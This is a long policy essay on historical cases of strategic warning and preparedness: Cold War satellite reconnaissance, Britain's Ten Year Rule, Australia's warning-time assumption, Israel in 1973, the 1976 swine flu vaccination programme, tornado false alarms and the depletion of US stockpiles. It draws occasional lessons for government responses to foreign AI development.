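In March 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told a gathering in Tennessee that the country had spent $35 billion to $40 billion on space, and that the knowledge gained from photography alone would be "worth ten times what the whole program has cost". He said Americans now knew how many missiles the enemy had, and that before then, "We were building things we didn't need to build." Johnson had said he wouldn't want to be quoted, but the press reported his remarks on 17 and 18 March, according to the NRO memorandum *Security and Space Reconnaissance* (1967). *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) quotes them at length.

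Taken literally, Johnson's remark puts the value of the photographs at $350 billion to $400 billion, or nine to ten years of all American military spending at the rate of the late 1950s. The entire Gaither package came to about one year of that spending. Johnson can't have meant savings from cancelled weapons, though he may have been thinking of a war that better knowledge helped to avoid, which nobody can price. He named no programme. The money spent on the things he said the country had built needlessly was already lost, so it shows the cost of ignorance rather than any savings from the satellites.

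The shelters were the most expensive of the programmes that Washington turned down. The government did not build them on the scale the panel had proposed, and according to War Room, mass construction did not begin until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Satellite photographs did not cause this decision, because Eisenhower had declined to start the programme long before the first film came back. U-2 photographs may have made him less afraid of a sudden Soviet lead, though they had covered too little territory to settle the matter.

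The missile count was also a weak argument against shelters, because a family needs protection from fallout whichever weapon causes it. In September 1961 the agencies noted that most of the Soviet Union's ability to attack the United States lay in bombers and submarine-launched missiles, and that even its small ICBM force gravely threatened a number of cities. Shelter building increased sharply after a crisis that began with U-2 photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, so in that case reconnaissance created demand for a standing defence.

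The count mattered far more for America's own missiles. Gresham reports that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wanted to size the new force to match the Soviet one, and that Strategic Air Command was pressing for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The country eventually built about a tenth of that. The new estimate plausibly helped McNamara resist, since 10,000 missiles would have been hard to justify against an enemy with 25. But the estimate should not be credited with the whole reduction of roughly 9,000 missiles, because the command's figure was an opening demand and the cost alone would probably have brought it down.

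Supporters of reconnaissance have a harder time explaining why the American force still grew to about 1,000 launchers, at least eight times as many as the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1963. If McNamara had matched the Soviet force shown in satellite images, he would have stopped much sooner.

He did have an argument for continuing. The agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. Starting from 125 launchers and adding 150 a year, the Soviet Union would have passed 1,000 in 1969, when a Minuteman ordered in 1962 would still be in service. The photographs showed what the Soviet Union had already built, so American planners had to guess what it would build next when deciding how many missiles they needed.

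Reconnaissance therefore achieved less than Johnson claimed. It took away the best argument for a much larger missile force and made an emergency programme on the Gaither scale hard to revive. Better intelligence let the government avoid paying for a standing defence against a Soviet force that did not exist. Soviet propaganda had encouraged the overestimates, which may have hurt Moscow too, since it ended up facing more American missiles.

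Even this modest claim might justify the expense. NRO gives no cost for CORONA, but the price of the Gaither shelters would have paid for all 145 missions at $155 million each. If reconnaissance deserves only a tenth of the credit for avoiding one programme of that size, it would still have paid for itself as long as a mission cost less than about $15 million. The satellites also kept photographing Soviet missiles, bombers and submarines until 1972, so the savings from one avoided programme did not have to justify their whole cost.

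### Why it paid

ICBM complexes were an easy target for CORONA in one respect, because they were large, fixed sites that were visible from above even when woods hid them from people on the ground. Analysts could count the complexes they found, and those who disagreed about Soviet intentions could look at the same pictures. Finished AI models can't be located and counted from photographs in this way.

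Soviet builders were also slow. To reach their highest forecast for 1963, the agencies had to assume that the time needed to bring a new site into service would fall to about 18 months. A photograph six months old could therefore still give a year's notice of a new complex. Adding 100 launchers a year would have required the Soviet Union to start a major construction programme, which the agencies expected to detect. They could wait for the next satellite and, if that failed, for the one after it. A source as slow as CORONA would be useless against a threat that developed in four months.

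Finally, the number of Soviet launchers bore directly on how many Minutemen Washington should buy, so the new count saved money on each missile it made unnecessary. The same argument is much weaker where a government spends little on defence to begin with. If perfect intelligence proved that no foreign AI threat existed, and Congress closed CAISI as a result, the government would save $10 million a year.

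## Planning on ten years' warning in Britain and Australia

Britain between the world wars and Australia from the 1970s took a bigger risk than Eisenhower had by counting on time to prepare. Each kept its forces small because it believed a major war was at least ten years away, long enough to build what it lacked. Both governments put this assumption in writing, so historians can check whether it saved money, whether signs of danger appeared in time, and whether the government started rebuilding when those signs appeared.

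### What Britain told its armed forces

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed forces to assume that the Empire would fight no great war for ten years and would need no expeditionary force for such a war, according to International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*. The Cabinet still wanted the forces to be able to expand. In 1924 the prime minister reminded Parliament that they should provide for enlarging their trained units in an emergency, according to Hansard (1924), the record of parliamentary debates.

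The original instruction would have expired in August 1929, but Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, removed the end date. From July 1928 the services had to assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years", according to *Introductory*, the first chapter of Michael Postan's official history of British war production. The ten-year period therefore restarted every day. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy, had to review the assumption every year, and any department could ask it to do so sooner, but the rule stayed in force unless someone won the argument for changing it.

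War came in September 1939, so the ten-year assumption was wrong from September 1929 onwards, though nobody could have known this in 1929. The first serious sign came in September 1931, when Japan invaded Manchuria. The service chiefs protested about the state of their forces, and the government revoked the rule in March 1932. The historian Stephen Roskill, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, says instead that it quietly lapsed in November 1933, the month in which ministers set up a committee to find out what the forces lacked. On either date, Britain still had about six years or more before the war, so the signs had come in time.

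### Whether the rule did the damage

According to International School History, defence spending fell from £692 million in 1919–20 to £115 million in 1921–22 and did not rise again until 1934–35. Another count has a higher starting figure and a low point of £102 million in 1932. The ten-year rule had little to do with the first and largest fall, since no government would have kept a wartime army after the war ended.

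Spending on weapons and stores is a better test. Postan's figures for the three services add up to about £25.7 million in the last financial year before Churchill's change and £24.5 million two years later, a fall within the margin of error in adding them. Spending fell more sharply the following year, to £21.1 million, as the Depression took hold and the navy built fewer ships. In the first year after the government revoked the rule, spending fell again, to about £20.1 million. If the rule had been the main thing holding spending down, spending should have started to rise.

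Historians disagree about how to divide the blame. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament policy, blames the rule, the hopeful foreign policy that made it acceptable, and a shortage of money that the Depression made worse. Some later historians think the rule hardly affected the services before about 1924 and had only a modest effect for the rest of the decade. *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, a London School of Economics thesis, argues that a belief among officials mattered more than disarmament or spending cuts. Ordinary firms had learned to mass-produce weapons during the First World War, so officials planning for the next war thought specialist arms makers were less important.

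The spending figures support those who blame a lack of money. But the figures leave out requests that the services never made because they expected the Treasury to cite the ten-year rule against them. The rule probably did most of its harm by giving the Treasury an easy reason to refuse.

### The years Britain lost after the warning

By the middle of 1933, officials were discussing Germany as a possible enemy. In the autumn of 1934 the Cabinet decided to fix the forces' deficiencies within five years. In May 1935, after two ministers returned from the Continent convinced that Hitler was serious, the government gave the air force an extra £1 million. It did not approve a large programme of modern aircraft until February 1936. By then almost four of the seven and a half years between the end of the rule and the war had passed.

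Part of the delay came from using old plans. According to Gibbs, ministers first tried to complete programmes from the 1920s, which international changes had already made out of date. They did not ask their advisers to work out what the country now needed until July 1935.

The Treasury had a serious case for going slowly. Chancellors argued that Britain could win only a long war, and that damaging the economy to buy weapons early would therefore weaken Britain. There was also a technical reason to wait. Postan's next chapter, *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, explains that much better aircraft were still in development in 1934 and 1935, and that the air staff did not want to fill their squadrons with aircraft that would soon be obsolete. It was sensible to wait for the Spitfire, but that argument did not justify delaying investment in factories, machine tools and trained workers, which Britain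 would need whichever aircraft it chose.

The table gives Postan's estimates of annual rearmament spending, in millions of pounds. The totals include government arms factories and cover more than the earlier figures do.

| Year ending March | Navy | Air force | Army | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 37.2 |
| 1936 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 60.7 |
| 1938 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 44.3 | 182.2 |
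| 1939 | 82.9 | 109.9 | 67.6 | 273.1 |

The last year alone cost more than Britain spent on weapons and stores in all ten lean years, when it averaged £23 million a year. But most of the last year's spending went on matching Germany, and Britain would have had to spend that money even with larger forces in the 1920s. Many of the aircraft and tanks it didn't buy would have been scrap by 1939. The assumption did save money, at little risk for about a decade.

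### What money could not quickly buy back

The serious loss was in industry. Britain had four large armament firms in 1913, but only Vickers-Armstrong was left by 1934. The arsenal at Woolwich employed 65,000 people in 1918 and fewer than 7,000 by 1933. The shipbuilding workforce halved between the early 1920s and 1935.

In April 1938 the Cabinet agreed to buy 12,000 aircraft in two years, as many as the manufacturers thought they could build. Money no longer limited the air force, but output fell behind schedule almost at once. More than a million and a half people were out of work at the end of 1937, but the firms could not train new staff fast enough. By September, to finish on time, firms would have had to triple their workforce from about 60,000 to 180,000 by January. Postan reports that they could not take on more than 8 per cent extra workers a month, a rate at which tripling takes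 over 14 months.

The air ministry got round this by having the main firms pass at least 35 per cent of their outstanding orders to outside companies. In the first half of 1939 the industry delivered 3,483 aircraft, when 3,155 had been planned.

The industry could recover so quickly partly because the ministry had kept it alive. Throughout the lean years, officials had shared out their few orders among about sixteen aircraft companies to preserve their design teams. Work was so scarce that Westland at one point made stainless steel beer barrels. The policy was cheap, as the air force never spent as much as £9 million a year on equipment in that period.

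The army, which spent about £2 million a year on equipment, had almost no capacity to revive. Tank design depended on one private company. The War Office ordered no modern tanks until December 1935 and received none until April 1937. That year, troops on manoeuvres used wooden dummies in place of heavier tanks. The comparison with the air force is imperfect, because the air force also had a stronger claim on funding once rearmament began. Even so, the army's experience suggests that a government relying on warning should cut equipment before it cuts the people who know how to make it.

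Small orders slowed recovery. The steel company Stewarts & Lloyds would not take on an important shell-making scheme unless the government approved a longer programme. In October 1936 an official took the chance to order £1.2 million of parts for 500 guns before he had proper authority. The Treasury allowed some of the order, calling it "a Christmas present".

Ministers also treated surge capacity as a reason to hold less in stock. In December 1937 the official in charge of aircraft production warned that factories might need 12 months to reach full wartime output. He said the government had to make up for that delay with either more factories and preparation or larger reserves of aircraft. Ministers promised the factories and cut the reserves of most types to nine weeks. For a few months, until the larger programme of 1938 replaced this decision, Britain had given up stocks for capacity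 it had not yet built.

### Why Australia expected ten years' notice

Britain had assumed peace without saying what would show that it was ending, but Australian planners were more careful. *Deterrence through denial* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021) traces the planners' reasoning to secret guidance from the early 1970s. No country in the region had the ships, aircraft and transportable forces to mount a sustained attack on Australia. Any country that wanted them would have to buy very expensive equipment, which it could not hide, and then spend years learning to use it. Australia would see this and expand its own forces in response.

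So Australia maintained what planners called a "core force and expansion base". It did not keep the larger, more ready force that a major war would require, or the stocks of missiles, munitions and fuel to match. The secret guidance of 1983 described this policy as "not without risks", and some people in government never trusted it. Dibb and Brabin-Smith both held senior defence posts, and Dibb ran the country's defence intelligence organisation, so they know the policy first-hand but are not neutral judges of it.

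The assumption held for about half a century, in the sense that nobody launched a major attack. Australia therefore saved the cost of a larger force, but the records do not show how much, because that depends on how large the force would have been.

This approach was weak because planners were watching for a country that would have to build its forces from nothing. China built a powerful navy and air force over two decades, and Australia could see it doing so. Once a country has such forces, it needs only to decide to attack, and Dibb and Brabin-Smith note that motive and intent can change relatively quickly. They also point out that a cyberattack on power or water supplies might come with no warning.

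As late as 2016, an Australian white paper implied that a major attack was unlikely for 20 years. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Speech* (2020), the defence minister explained that a review begun in 2019 had found the region deteriorating much faster than the government had predicted. The Defence Strategic Update abandoned the assumption of ten years' warning in July 2020. Australia had been watching China throughout, so the failure was that officials were slow to change what they concluded from the evidence.

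### What Australia did next

The Australian Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* (2020) set out plans to spend about A$270 billion on new and improved equipment over ten years. Hellyer (2020) pointed out that the government had reaffirmed the funding line in the 2016 white paper and extended it for four years, so it kept the budget that went with the assumption of ten years' warning even after dropping that assumption.

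The government also decided to improve its intelligence gathering and extend its long-range radar over the Pacific, according to The Strategist's *Strategic update shows shift in Australia’s defence outlook in uncertain times*. This is consistent with expecting less warning, which gives a country more reason to pay for any warning it can get.

In 2023 an independent review for the next government agreed that Australia could no longer rely on warning time, and the first National Defence Strategy followed in 2024. The government revised that strategy in April 2026. It plans to spend A$887 billion on defence over the next decade, including A$53 billion of new money, and to raise defence spending to 3 per cent of national output by 2033–34, according to Defense News' *Australia refines its defense strategy and investment plan* (2026). The new money adds about 6 per cent to what the government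 already intended to spend. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, described the new strategy as a continuation of the old one.

Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) told Defense News that Australia may have "one or two years to really get ready" (*Australia signals greater defense investment, but is urgency still lacking?*, 2026). The plans don't fit that timetable. A programme for medium-range air defence, which Australia seriously lacks, is not due to begin until 2026, six years after the update. Recent wars have drained Western stocks of interceptor missiles, so Australia may not get them quickly even with extra money. In November, ASPI's *Strategy meets reality* (2026) described the remaining challenge as delivery.

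But Davis was talking about a possible war over Taiwan, which Australia could decide to stay out of. The old assumption was about a major attack on Australia itself, and no such attack has happened since 2020. If none comes in the next decade either, planners will have dropped the assumption earlier than they needed to. Given how long Australia takes to buy equipment, that would be less dangerous than dropping it too late.

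### Who has to end the assumption

The yearly review of Britain's 1928 rule was a decent safeguard on paper, but the rule continued by default. To end it, the service chiefs had to prove that the world had become more dangerous, while the Treasury did not have to justify keeping it. A better rule would lapse on a fixed date unless a named minister renewed it and gave reasons. Like Australia's, it would also list the signs that should end it, and these would cover intentions as well as equipment.

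Dibb and Brabin-Smith propose a national intelligence officer for warning, and want decision-makers to take part in net assessments. They cite the political scientist Richard Betts, who thinks leaders often fail to act on an alarm for fear of making a crisis worse. A warning officer would help raise the alarm. But in Britain, chancellors went on limiting rearmament for six years after the service chiefs got the ten-year rule revoked. Ending the assumption of ten years' warning should therefore also release some money, at least enough to start training workers and ordering machine tools.

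How often a government needs to review its assumption about warning time depends on how far that time exceeds the time it needs to prepare. If Britain had ten years' warning and needed five to rebuild, a yearly review would use up at most one of the five spare years. Advanced AI leaves much less spare time. An official who assumes that Chinese models will always be five months behind is using the same kind of rule as Churchill's. If repairs take three months, only two months are spare, so someone has to check the assumption every few weeks.

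## False alarms in Israel in 1973 and in the swine flu programme of 1976

Israel in 1973 counted on much shorter notice of war than Britain and Australia, which counted on years. It kept a small regular army on its borders and planned to call up civilian reservists when war was near. According to an official history from the US Department of Defense, the prime minister, Golda Meir, and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, believed they would get clear intelligence at least two days before an attack, enough time to mobilise. A government that relies on such short notice has to act on some warnings that prove wrong. Each false alarm costs money and may make leaders slower to act on the next warning.

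### The alarm of spring 1973

In April 1973 Israel learned from a good source that war might break out that summer. Ynetnews' *Ex-IDF chief's testimony reveals truth hidden from public* quotes what David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, later told the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the October 1973 war. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, called the chance of war slim or very slim, which in the army's usage meant there would be no war. Elazar agreed that the chance was low but thought it was the highest since the war of 1967. He ordered measures to make the army readier, at a cost of 60 million over the existing budget.

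The article gives this sum in shekels, but Israel still used the Israeli pound in 1973. At the official rate of 4.2 pounds to the dollar, the measures cost about $14 million. Not all of that was the cost of a false alarm, because any training or equipment it paid for was still useful in October.

In May the Egyptian army stood down. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) recounts that insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm during the Blue-White alert, and that neither Dayan nor Elazar readily challenged him afterwards. If so, the false alarm did more harm by raising Zeira's standing than by costing $14 million.

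On this account, Zeira had also been right for the wrong reason. The warning was correct that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, intended to attack in May, but he delayed because Syria's president, Hafez Assad, asked him to wait while Syrian forces absorbed new Soviet weapons. If Israeli analysts had investigated why Egypt stood down, they might have learned that the danger would return within months.

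*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), a study based on the minutes of government and general staff meetings, disputes much of the usual story. It argues that Israeli leaders did not think war was imminent in the spring of 1973, and that their measures did not deter Egypt and Syria. It also connects Israel's partial call-up of reserves to the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, not to the threat of war as in the usual version.

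According to the same study, officials had believed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel. The arrival of Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft in Egypt in April alarmed them because it made such strikes possible. The government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, which was close to the actual date, but the army ignored the instruction when the time came.

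Elazar's testimony fits this account fairly well, since he spoke of a war in summer and said the chance was low. If leaders never expected an attack in May, the failure in October was caused less by a false alarm than by an instruction that nobody enforced. Minutes are better evidence than memoirs of what leaders believed at the time, but they are weaker evidence of Zeira's influence, because people seldom say in a meeting that they have stopped arguing with a colleague.

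### Ten hours instead of two days

QOSHE reports that Israel received 11 warnings of war from foreign intelligence sources in September, and that King Hussein of Jordan came to warn Meir on 25 September. Egypt then announced a military exercise by the Suez Canal for the first week of October. Elazar told the commission that Egypt had held such exercises before and that intelligence officers knew what they looked like. Harmless exercises had made Israeli officers less suspicious, much as false alarms might have. Egypt and Syria also supplied false reports about how much they feared Israel, according to an army investigation described in The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*.

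Israel had paid for an emergency source of warning behind Egyptian lines, but Zeira refused to activate it, so the government went without that intelligence when it needed it most.

Elazar's deputy, Israel Tal, wanted to call up the reserves. In Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, he argues that if he was wrong, Israel would have wasted money and spoiled some holidays, but if Elazar was wrong, it would face disaster. His reasoning matches the cost model, in which a cheap mobilisation is worth ordering even if the warning is probably false. Tal left out the risk that a full call-up might provoke the war it was meant to prepare for.

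On 5 October, Elazar took the smaller step of putting the regular army on high alert and reinforcing the front lines, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. He and Dayan did not properly consider the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold until the reserves arrived.

The decisive warning came from Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat and Israel's most important source in Egypt. It reached Israel at 4 a.m. on 6 October, about ten hours before the attack, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*. This was about a fifth of the notice Israel had planned on, and its leaders used half of it to decide on their response. Elazar recommended full mobilisation at five. Ministers met at 8:05 to discuss how many reservists to call, as Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records, and the call-up began at about nine. The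 first reservists were just reaching their bases when the war started at 1:50 p.m.

JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War* reported that Elazar later said the war would have looked different if Israel had called up the reserves 24 or 48 hours earlier. The Agranat Commission (1974) concluded that he should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week before the war. A partial mobilisation would probably have been worth the money even if Egypt had only been holding an exercise. But Egypt might have seen the call-up and postponed its attack again, and Elazar would then have had to explain a second apparent false alarm in five months.

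### Vaccinating a country against a virus that disappeared

In January 1976 respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, a crowded army training base in New Jersey. Most of the flu patients had an ordinary strain, but by mid-February laboratories had found swine flu in samples from five soldiers. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006) report in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* that it killed one soldier and put 12 others in hospital. They estimate from blood tests that about 230 recruits caught it.

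The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, had to decide quickly. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account, co-written by David Sencer, who ran the agency at the time. The virus had passed from person to person, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the season's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not make more for several months.

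An advisory committee recommended vaccination on 10 March. Sencer's agency proposed that the government buy enough vaccine for everyone, and President Gerald Ford agreed. Congress provided $137 million as part of a $1.9 billion bill, so newspapers reported the larger figure as the programme's cost, and much of the public believed it.

The programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, or roughly one American in five. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne gives 43 million in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Doctors then began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. Early data suggested that people who had the vaccine were about seven times as likely as others to develop the syndrome, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one extra case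 per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases. If both figures are right, about 75 of the people vaccinated would have developed the syndrome anyway.

Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Nobody had found the swine flu virus outside Fort Dix. The suspension also stopped vaccination against the ordinary strain, which did not resume for people at high risk until February.

### Why a reasonable decision damaged trust

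The 1918 pandemic killed about 546,000 Americans, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. Suppose that officials in March 1976 saw a 1 per cent chance of another pandemic as deadly, and expected vaccination to prevent half the deaths. The programme would then have saved 2,730 lives on average, at about $50,000 each. If the possible pandemic were only a tenth as deadly, each life saved would cost about $500,000. At $50,000 per life, vaccination was well worth the money, even though it would probably prove unnecessary.

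This calculation supports making the vaccine, but not any particular date for starting to use it. By late February, doctors had tested 95 more patients at Fort Dix without finding swine flu, and the last soldier known to have it had entered hospital on 9 February. One member of the advisory committee wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait, which would have kept a response available without exposing anyone to a side effect.

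Kilbourne insisted on immediate vaccination, and officials feared that the disease would spread faster than they could vaccinate. The programme vaccinated about 4.5 million people a week, and at that speed it would have taken nearly a year to protect the whole population. A sensible compromise might have been to vaccinate those at highest risk and hold the other doses until the virus appeared somewhere else. Sencer and Millar defend the government's caution but accept that the decision to begin because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserves serious debate.

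Because the virus did not spread, the public could see people the vaccine might have harmed but nobody it had saved from swine flu. Sencer and Millar argue that if the virus had spread, the benefit would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. A decision can be right on the available evidence and still turn out badly, but people whose relatives have fallen ill rarely judge a government by the evidence it had at the time.

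Officials also made avoidable mistakes. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines. A member of the Surgeon General's staff returned it with the note "This is not a problem." Months later, manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims. Their refusal suggested to the public that something was wrong with the vaccine. Preparing the law in advance would have taken very little effort.

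Ford made matters worse by announcing the programme at a press conference and posing for photographs as he received his own injection, which led people to suspect a political motive. A president's personal commitment also makes a programme harder to revise when the evidence changes. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines and a loss of confidence in decision-makers.

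### Whether people stop listening

The false alarms in Israel and over swine flu are single cases, so neither can show how much false alarms generally weaken later responses. Tornado warnings provide far more data, because the US National Weather Service issues them often and about three-quarters are false. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used these records in their 2009 paper *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*.

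"False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties" compared American areas with different shares of false warnings, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Its regression adjusted for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of notice. Where the false-alarm share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher.

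This is a large effect on the outcome that matters most, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways their data did not capture.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a warning about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act. Yet a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and almost two-thirds rated them as very rare. It is hard to see how people could lose patience with false alarms they hadn't noticed, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

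Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 adults in the American Southeast and found that the actual rate of false tornado warnings did not predict whether people protected themselves. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. However, the average false alarm rate was above 85 per cent, and about 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. With so few low-rate counties for comparison, the surveys could easily have missed a moderate effect. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect either.

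These studies suggest that false alarms may do some harm, but that people don't simply stop responding. Issuing fewer warnings is also risky. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined both kinds of error, and Lim and colleagues report that missed tornadoes, too, lowered trust in the weather service. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters raised their threshold for a warning without becoming more skilful, so they gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave less notice. Simmons saw merit in reducing false alarms, but his 2009 study with Sutter had found that false alarms and notice affected casualties about equally, so moving the threshold could not reduce them.

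Householders hear many tornado warnings, while a minister may see only a few strategic warnings and will remember who was wrong. The tornado research is therefore weak evidence of how a cabinet would react to a second mistaken report on a foreign AI programme. Israel's Blue-White alert of 1973 is a closer comparison, but historians disagree about its effects.

### Smaller steps that a government can undo

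Governments can reduce the harm from false alarms by responding in stages. In 1976 the first stage was to keep alive the roosters needed for vaccine production. Officials could then have ordered the vaccine, offered it to people at high risk, and waited for evidence of wider spread before vaccinating everyone else. If a cyber agency received a warning about a new foreign AI model, it could likewise ask power companies to postpone software changes, then restrict remote access, and disconnect systems only if an attack began. The first two measures would be inconvenient but easy to reverse.

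A warning can also cover fewer people. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that when the weather service warned whole counties, Americans spent 234 million hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under warnings. Warning only the area in a storm's path reduces that time without requiring forecasters to miss more storms.

Staged responses fail when an early step reassures leaders without making the next one faster. Keeping the roosters saved several months of vaccine production time. Elazar's alert of 5 October strengthened the front but did not speed up the mobilisation of reservists. Officials should judge each early step mainly by how much it shortens the rest of the mobilisation.

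Low-level alerts may also have little effect on their own. The weather service issues a tornado watch when conditions are dangerous and a warning when a tornado is present or imminent. According to a book by Simmons and Sutter, quoted by TraderPlanet, watches do not directly reduce casualties, though they help the warning process. Some steps can't be undone, such as a vaccination or a call-up that has already frightened a neighbouring country.

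Explaining a false alarm afterwards may limit the loss of trust. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that agencies can reduce scepticism about both a warning and its issuer by being open. Trainor and colleagues note that the weather service had no way to tell people that a tornado warning had been false, or why. An intelligence agency would find such explanations harder to give, because an honest one might expose its source of information.

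### What standing defences avoid

A standing defence doesn't require a last-minute decision about whether to mobilise. But in 1972 Elazar ordered his headquarters to put more resources into strengthening the Israeli army than into daily alertness. He told the commission that keeping the army on constant high alert could have left it less prepared if war came years later.

A government can also build a standing defence against a threat that never appears. If the United States had vaccinated everyone against swine flu every year to avoid another hurried decision, it would have repeated the expense and the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome each time, against a virus that never spread beyond Fort Dix. A vaccine stockpile would have avoided the injuries, but the government would still have had to replace doses as they expired. Officials are less likely to have to justify such spending, because nobody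 calls it a false alarm when a year passes without the threat appearing.

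## Emergency stockpiles in the United States and Finland

A stockpile is the easiest standing defence to inspect, because someone can count the boxes and check the expiry dates. The US Strategic National Stockpile, which Congress set up in 1999, holds drugs, vaccines and medical equipment for emergencies. It distributed most of its protective masks in 2009 and had replaced few of them when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Finland had steadier funding and a system for using stocks before they expired, but it still sent out expired masks in spring 2020.

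### What happened to the masks

An N95 respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters out most airborne particles. The US Strategic National Stockpile bought 104 million of them in 2006 with emergency pandemic influenza funds, according to Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues in *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain*. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, it sent about three-quarters of them to the states. The National Academies' *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2016) puts the number sent at 85.1 million, citing the stockpile's director, Greg Burel. The releases listed in CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* add up to 98.5 million. By any of these counts, the stockpile released most of the respirators it had bought.

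Manufacturers asked the government to restock immediately, and an association of state health officials repeated the request in 2010. Restocking was affordable. Respirators cost about 85 cents each before the 2020 shortage, so replacing 85.1 million would have cost about $72 million, roughly an eighth of the stockpile's yearly budget. Emergency funds had paid for the originals, but replacements had to compete with everything else in the ordinary budget.

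That budget was shrinking. ProPublica reports that the Obama administration asked for $655 million for fiscal 2012 and Congress provided $534 million. The $121 million difference would have paid for the masks with $49 million left over. Automatic spending cuts followed, and for 2013 the administration itself asked for only $486 million. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, told Congress that replacing expiring drugs, such as anthrax treatments, would take priority.

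Officials had a sensible reason for this choice. Hospitals and builders buy masks every day, but the government may be the only customer for an anthrax treatment, and the company that makes it may stop production if the government doesn't buy it. CBS News reports that officials planned to buy masks on the open market in a crisis, and meanwhile paid for research into better ones. The plan seemed to work during the Ebola outbreak of 2014, when suppliers redirected equipment to the hospitals that needed it.

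But very few Americans caught Ebola, and Patel and colleagues, who included Burel, warned in 2017 that redirecting supplies might not work in a wider outbreak. American factories made about 1.5 billion N95 respirators a year, while health workers would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion in a severe influenza pandemic. Much of the supply came from abroad, and foreign governments might stop exports. In 2009, orders had built up a backlog of two to three years. The people running the stockpile therefore knew that they might not be able to buy enough on the open market.

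By March 2020 the US stockpile had about 12 million usable N95 respirators and 5 million expired ones, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*.

| N95 respirators | Number |
|---|---|
| Bought in 2006 | 104 million |
| Issued in 2009 | About 85 million |
| Usable in March 2020 | About 12 million |
| Expired in March 2020 | 5 million |
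| Planned purchases over 18 months, March 2020 | 500 million |
| Needed in a severe influenza pandemic | 1.7 to 3.5 billion |

The 17 million masks in store were probably not all among the 19 million left over from 2009, although the totals are close. Many respirators that hospitals had stored for the 2009 pandemic began to expire about five years later, according to HICprevent's *As 2009 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals face 'sticker shock'*. If the stockpile's masks lasted as long, the 12 million still usable must have come from purchases after 2009, which were far too small to refill the reserve.

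Kuiken and Gottron (2023) conclude in *The Strategic National Stockpile* that demand would probably have exceeded supply even if the reserve had been full, because officials had never planned to supply the whole country through a long emergency. Even 104 million masks would have met only 3 to 6 per cent of the estimated need, though they might have protected hospital staff for some weeks while factories increased production. The 17 million available, some of them expired, gave factories much less time.

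### Ventilators without a mechanic

Machines also deteriorate in storage. *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (The New York Times, 1 April 2020) reported that 2,109 of the stockpile's ventilators were unavailable, about one for every five that President Trump had said were ready. A maintenance contract had expired the previous August, and maintenance then stopped for about five months. Vyaire, which had lost the work, protested against the choice of Agiliti as its successor, and Agiliti could not begin the $38 million job until late January.

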